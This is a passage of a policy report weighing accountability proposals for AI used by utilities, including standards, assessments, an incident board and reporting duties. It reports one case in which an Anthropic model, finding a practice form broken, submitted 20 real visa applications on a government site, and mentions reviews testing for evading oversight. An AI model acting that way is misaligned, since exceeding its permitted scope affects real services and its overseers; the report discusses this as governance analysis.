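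Until recently most insurance policies didn't mention AI, so insurers and customers were left to argue after a loss about whether it was covered. Insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Such an exclusion could apply to a language-model assistant but not to an ordinary model that forecasts demand. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its liability policies, covering almost any use of AI.

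Insurers have good reason to worry, because one fault in a shared product could affect many customers at once. An insurer that covered 50 utilities for $20 million each could owe $1 billion in a single year.

Some insurers instead sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies against AI that performs worse than promised, and its specialists assess the model before setting a price. This gives a vendor a financial reason to let an outsider examine its product. But the insurer assesses only how often the model is likely to be wrong, so a utility would still have to find out for itself whether its staff would notice the errors.

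## Which new accountability arrangements are proposed, and what are the objections?

Companies, trade groups and think tanks have proposed ways to fill the gaps in existing law. Nearly all the proposals are American, and none is in force. Several of these groups would make money if governments adopted their ideas, which helps to explain what those groups emphasise but doesn't make the ideas wrong.

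### Binding minimum standards

A legal minimum standard would apply to the AI uses that could do the most harm. It could require the transmission company to check the origin of every document its assistant uses, and to rehearse running the grid without the assistant. A utility may now leave a weakness in place because its customers bear most of the loss. Under the standard, it would face a penalty.

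Advocates disagree about who new rules should apply to. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint of 21 October 2026, proposes that governments require model developers, hosting services, businesses that deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI sells models, so it gains from rules that put part of the burden on its customers. The proposed duties cover security but not the quality of the AI's advice.

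In November, the OT Cyber Coalition published 18 recommendations, including stronger requirements for manufacturers to build security into their products (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The coalition's founding members sell security for operational technology (OT), so they would profit from most such rules. A month earlier, the coalition had asked CISA for binding rules on the government's own equipment, as Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*. Federal civilian agencies use more than 8,000 buildings, with their own power, water and access controls. CISA could issue these rules without a new law, and the results would give Congress some evidence before it regulated private companies.

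Two MITRE papers consider where regulation should start. Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* adapts established cybersecurity practice to rank the risks, should Congress decide to regulate. *Assuring AI Security Safety Through AI Regulation* (2024) favours separate requirements for each sector, based on how the sector uses AI. Under that approach, a regulator would deal with AI that gives switching advice long before a chatbot that drafts letters. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, and it might well get some of the work that regulation creates.

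John Strand, who owns a security testing firm, told The IT Nerd that many standards come from people who don't understand old equipment. Some control systems have run for decades, and their owners can't replace or even isolate them without risking the supply of power or water. A utility with such systems would be in breach of an order to modernise, however hard it tried to comply.

A rule could avoid this by setting the required result and letting the utility choose the method. *Cyber Physical Resilience*, a report by PCAST, a council of scientists that advises the US president, recommended goals for the minimum service people should receive. For example, a grid company might have to keep hospitals and water pumps supplied for 72 hours with all its AI switched off. A company with old equipment could meet that goal by hand or with conventional automation. But the regulator would have to watch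 a test, which takes more time and skill than reading a policy.

### What happened when grid rules became mandatory

The US grid has already gone from voluntary reliability standards to binding ones. Two years after the 2003 blackout, Congress passed a law that allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to make the standards enforceable, and the first 83 took effect in June 2007.

The electricity industry still writes its own reliability standards. A team of mostly grid company engineers drafts a standard, which then needs a weighted two-thirds majority from voters in ten groups, including utilities, large customers and regulators. The board of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) then adopts it, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) either approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a subject but can't write the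 text itself. This process brings in people who know how a grid works, but it also gives the regulated companies a strong influence over their own obligations.

Six regional bodies check compliance, auditing the companies that run the high-voltage grid about every three years. Companies also report many violations themselves, partly because doing so reduces the penalty. The largest penalties have followed blackouts. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout. The Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in California, accepted a $12 million penalty after one in 2011, but $9 million of it went into improving the district's own grid. When a public utility's fine isn't spent this way, it takes money from the customers the rules are meant to protect.

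The standards have had mixed results. They directly address trees growing into major transmission lines, and this now rarely happens. But in 2011, four years after the standards became binding, a blackout cut off about 2.7 million customers in the American Southwest and Mexico. Investigators again found that grid staff could not see trouble developing on neighbouring networks.

Winter rules for power plants provide the best comparison of voluntary and binding standards. In February 2011, plants froze in Texas and customers lost power. FERC and NERC staff recommended that plant owners prepare for winter, and NERC turned the advice into a voluntary guideline. Plants froze again in February 2021, on a much larger scale, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and over 200 died. FERC approved the first binding cold-weather standards that August, and they took effect in 2023. During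 severe cold in January 2025, grid companies did not have to cut customers off, and FERC and NERC reported that power plants had performed better. The federal standards may deserve only part of the credit, because that storm was milder than the one in 2021 and Texas had passed its own winter rules in the meantime.

Those ten years show that a voluntary guideline can fail. They also count against the mandatory system, which existed throughout but produced no rule on a known danger until after the disaster.

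There is also good evidence of compliance for its own sake. In 2013 FERC let NERC retire 34 requirements because they did little for reliability or duplicated others. Until then, companies had paid staff to document that they met these requirements, and auditors had checked the documents.

The precedent supports binding rules where engineers already understand the failure and the remedy, as with trees and frozen pipes. It gives less support to detailed rules for AI assistants, because nobody yet knows which requirements would prevent the most harm. Requiring a tested fallback is the exception, because a fallback is useful whatever goes wrong with the AI.

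The water sector has no equivalent system. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states and two water trade groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. One of the groups, the American Water Works Association, prefers a body like NERC, in which utilities would write the rules and the agency would approve them. A 2024 House bill would have created one. The association's members would have more influence over the rules under that arrangement, but they could no longer object that the rules were written by people with no experience running a water system.

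### Independent assessment before use and after updates

The transmission company's IT staff could install an untested model because the company treated the installation as a routine update. A legal duty to get an outside assessment before first use and after each major change would address this.

Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, propose an "AI Assurance Compact" among AI developers, government and infrastructure operators. Both work at the McCrary Institute, a research centre at Auburn University. AI systems whose failure could have grave consequences would have to pass independent review before release and face new scrutiny after material changes. Evaluators would work inside the leading developers, with access comparable to an employee's. If safeguards fell short, the government could order a developer to stop until there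 was evidence that continuing was safe.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a narrower plan in which the government would get 30 days to review any new model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would test for 10 to 15 dangerous skills, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and a similar number of worrying behaviours, such as evading oversight. CSIS does not expect the review to find every problem, and it wants a high bar for delaying a release beyond 30 days.

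A review like that could protect the country from a dangerous model, but it wouldn't check the advice that operators get on a night shift. A small forecasting model wired directly to a generator wouldn't be reviewed at all, because it would never reach the computing threshold. For infrastructure, what the AI can affect is a better trigger for review than how much computing went into it. Cilluffo and Sellers come closer to this, because they also want infrastructure operators to have evidence specific to the task and the site.

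Frequent updates make any such duty hard to carry out. If a vendor issues a new version every month and each review takes 30 days, the reviewers clear one version just as the next arrives. An urgent security fix would have to wait for the same review, leaving attackers time to exploit the flaw.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan for future changes with its application. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it tests them as the plan specifies. A vendor of control-room AI could likewise get advance approval for small changes and security fixes, while a new underlying model would need a fresh assessment. However, a "material" change is hard to define, because a change that looks very small, such as adding one corrupted manual to the assistant's library, could still matter.

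Methods of assessment are also immature. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype framework that its developers tested on two tools, one at a large private firm and one that allocates housing for a public agency. They found early evidence that the framework was usable and could identify problems specific to each system. Neither tool had to give advice during an emergency such as a storm. If a government required assessments now, many of the resulting certificates would probably be of uncertain value.

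### An accident board for AI

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It can't fine anyone or write rules, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies risk less by cooperating. The board publishes its findings, recommends changes and tracks whether anyone makes them.

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill in Congress that would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents. Such a board would mainly address lost information. It could discover that the same faulty advice had reached several utilities, and tell all of them. It could also investigate why nobody had removed the document, instead of stopping at the person who opened the breaker.

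*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record. It describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. None went any further. The public learned of the episode from Anthropic's own report, which an independent board could have checked.

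The United States has already tried a weaker version of such a board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which DHS set up in 2022 with officials and industry experts. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some members worked for companies that competed with those under review. Even so, in 2024 it published a blunt report on security failures at Microsoft. DHS dismissed the members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A new board would need members whom the government could not easily remove and a legal right to demand logs.

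A more basic objection is that a separate AI board may be unnecessary, since FERC and NERC already investigate large blackouts and know far more about switching than an AI board would. The best reply is that their expertise is limited to the grid. If the same model gave misleading output to a power company, a waterworks and a railway in one month, no existing investigator would be responsible for connecting the three incidents. A small board that lent AI specialists to existing investigators might do this for less money than a large one that ran every inquiry.

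### Protecting those who report and punishing those who conceal

Legal protection for reporting AI failures and penalties for concealing them work better together, because protection lowers the fine needed to make reporting the cheaper choice. Suppose, as before, that a report costs a company $100,000 and that a concealed failure has a 5% chance of coming to light. The fine must then exceed $2 million for reporting to be cheaper. If legal protection reduces the cost of a report to $20,000, a fine of just over $400,000 is enough, and a small utility could survive that.

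Hoefer reports that the White House's AI task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and has asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for this. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on 25 June, that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. Cilluffo and Sellers propose extending the duty to warn so that affected organisations, as well as the government, are told of serious incidents. They would also require companies to preserve the evidence, and would give evaluators protected channels for reporting their findings.

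Penalties for concealment have often been too small or too late. General Motors employees knew for about a decade of problems with an ignition switch that could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. A compensation fund later linked the switch to 124 deaths. In 2014 the safety regulator fined the company the legal maximum of $35 million, about two hours of its revenue, for reporting the defect late. General Motors paid another $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case.

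Heavier penalties could backfire if the law punishes only companies that know of a fault, because their lawyers may advise them not to look for one. A law could counter this by requiring infrastructure operators to keep logs of the AI's advice and review a sample of them, so that failing to check would itself be a breach. It would also have to allow good-faith delays, because engineers who see one odd recommendation may need a few weeks to work out whether it means anything. A two-day reporting deadline would produce a flood of reports that nobody could use.

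### Naming AI a critical infrastructure sector

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. In *The Invisible Backbone*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, calls on the president to add it. The proposed sector would include model developers, data centres, chipmakers and the services that deliver models to customers.

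Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give it a lead federal agency, which would coordinate with the industry, share intelligence and develop security standards. AI companies would have to report serious cyber incidents under CIRCIA once its final rule takes effect. The agency would also identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage, which would address the danger that many utilities depend on the same model without knowing it. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) adds that a disruption at a data centre could set off failures in other critical systems.

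CISA has proposed four tests for a new critical infrastructure sector. It must be a coherent group of assets, its disruption must be debilitating, existing arrangements must be inadequate, and coordination must help. Attempts to designate space and the bioeconomy as sectors have both failed. Officials said in 2024 that space was already part of many other sectors, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no comparable regulator and faces unusual threats, such as poisoned training data. The lack of a regulator is the stronger argument. But AI overlaps with other sectors at least as much as space does, so the government could easily reject it for the same reason.

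CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports doubts from two former officials who now work for contractors. Matt Hayden expects agencies to fight over which of them would lead. He says a programme DHS introduced in July already lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, expects the largest AI companies to be designated critical infrastructure eventually, but says the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

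Designation also brings federal security services, often for free. Some of the world's richest companies would then compete with rural waterworks for an understaffed agency's time. The reporting duty would do little to help night-shift staff, since bad advice from an old manual is not a cyber incident. Adding the main developers to the existing IT sector would bring many of the same benefits sooner.

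### Money and shared experts for small utilities

Many rules would fail at small utilities that can't afford to follow them. CSIS wants Congress to fund repairs at local utilities, and the OT Cyber Coalition asks for better funding for infrastructure operators with few resources. CyberScoop reports that the Trump administration has signalled support for renewing a grant programme that pays for cybersecurity at rural utilities.

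Utilities get more for their money by sharing staff. If 50 utilities, each with 3,000 customers, jointly hired five specialists at $150,000 a year each, every utility would pay $15,000 a year, or $5 per customer, for about 23 days of a specialist's time. That is enough to test a fallback and check a vendor's contract, but not to monitor the system every day.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced in September 2026 that the company would help protect critical infrastructure, including water systems and electricity providers. The commitment is worth $1 billion in subsidised access to models, training, technical support and partnerships, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Much of this is a discount on OpenAI's own products, and a utility that comes to rely on them may have to pay full price later.

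A critic quoted by CPO Magazine objects to spending public money on "putting AI on top of insecure infrastructure" before paying for the basics, such as taking controllers off the public internet, keeping backups and making somebody responsible for security. Recent attacks support this objection. Greig reports that attackers had reached hundreds of American water systems in at least 12 states, largely through equipment that had weak passwords or should never have been online. CSIS would reply that AI is also the fastest way to find such weaknesses. A grant that paid for both finding and fixing them could address both concerns.

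Small utilities often can't run advanced tools themselves, so OpenAI plans to reach them through security contractors. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this moves more of the risk of poor oversight onto the contractors. One careless contractor could expose all its customers at once. Public money should therefore pay for someone who works for the utilities and can check the contractor.

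### The case against new rules

A serious objection to regulation is that rules may be out of date by the time they take effect, and the grid provides some evidence for this. FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on supplier risk in July 2016, and the standard became enforceable in October 2020. That took just over four years, about as long as ChatGPT has existed. A rule for AI assistants that took as long might describe products that no longer existed, and companies would still have to prove that they complied.

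Delays for approval also cost money. Suppose an AI tool that spots failing transformers would save a utility's customers $4 million a year in outages. A six-month approval process would cost them $2 million in lost savings. If a bad recommendation could cause a $50 million blackout, the approval is worth its cost only if it cuts the chance of that blackout by at least four percentage points. It almost certainly wouldn't cut the chance by that much for a tool that only tells engineers which transformer to inspect.

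Rules may also favour large firms. Compliance costs of $500,000 a year would take 25% of revenue from a vendor with $2 million in sales, but 0.1% from one with $500 million. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites dropped small technology suppliers more often than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17% within a week. Most of the increase had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. If control-room AI followed the advertising pattern, grid safety rules could leave more utilities dependent on a single product.

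Legislators may also not know enough to write good rules. "This is such an exploratory exercise for so many of us," said Josh Brecheen, who chairs a House oversight subcommittee, in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, prefers a "social contract" in which government and industry work as partners, which would place fewer obligations on his members than a rule would.

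According to CSIS, the Trump administration considers detailed national rules a threat to innovation and to the US position in the race with China, but this view "has not been substantiated". Pendleton and colleagues argue that the AI boom is strong enough to bear the cost of safety measures, and add that some leading developers have suggested more oversight. Those developers could also afford to comply more easily than their smaller rivals.

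The objections apply most strongly to broad rules that prescribe methods and cover every use of AI. They are much weaker against a short rule that requires a tested fallback only where an AI's advice or actions could cut off service to a city. Such a rule wouldn't become outdated quickly, because it sets no requirements for the model. It wouldn't delay harmless tools, and the utility would be responsible for complying instead of a small vendor.

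### What would settle the disagreements

The dispute is partly about values, such as how much people should add to their bills to avoid a rare disaster, but much of it is about facts that nobody has collected.

Supporters of binding rules think companies won't fix enough problems without them. New York's new inventories could help test this if the state published how many utilities had a tested fallback before anyone required one. If nearly all of them did, requiring one would add little except paperwork.

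People also disagree about whether to regulate the model or its use. Investigators could help settle this by sorting a hundred AI errors in control rooms by origin. If most came from the model itself, review before release would be more useful, but if most came from old documents, bad connections or hurried staff, regulators should concentrate on the site. Nobody has done this count, though the examples available so far point to the site.

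The effect on small vendors should become clearer after December 2027, when the EU's high-risk duties are due to apply. Researchers could then compare prices and the number of vendors in Europe with those in countries that have no such rules. They would have to account for vendors that launched early to keep their products exempt.

Evidence on legal protection may come sooner. If the 2015 information-sharing act lapses again, ISACs could count the warnings they receive before, during and after the gap. A steep fall would suggest that protection matters a great deal, and a steady count that companies stay silent for other reasons.

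The table rates how far each proposal addresses four kinds of failure. The ratings are judgements that assume a government adopts the proposal in a workable form and funds it.

| Proposal | Staff miss AI errors | Warnings get lost | Known weaknesses stay | One fault hits many utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding minimum standards | Partly, if they require drills | Little | Strongly | Partly |
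| Independent assessment | Strongly, if it tests a real shift | Little | Partly | Partly |
| AI accident board | Partly, after the event | Strongly | Partly | Partly |
| Protection for reporting, penalties for concealment | Little | Strongly | Partly | Partly |
| AI as a critical infrastructure sector | Little | Partly | Little | Partly |
| Money and shared experts | Partly | Partly | Strongly, at small utilities | Little |
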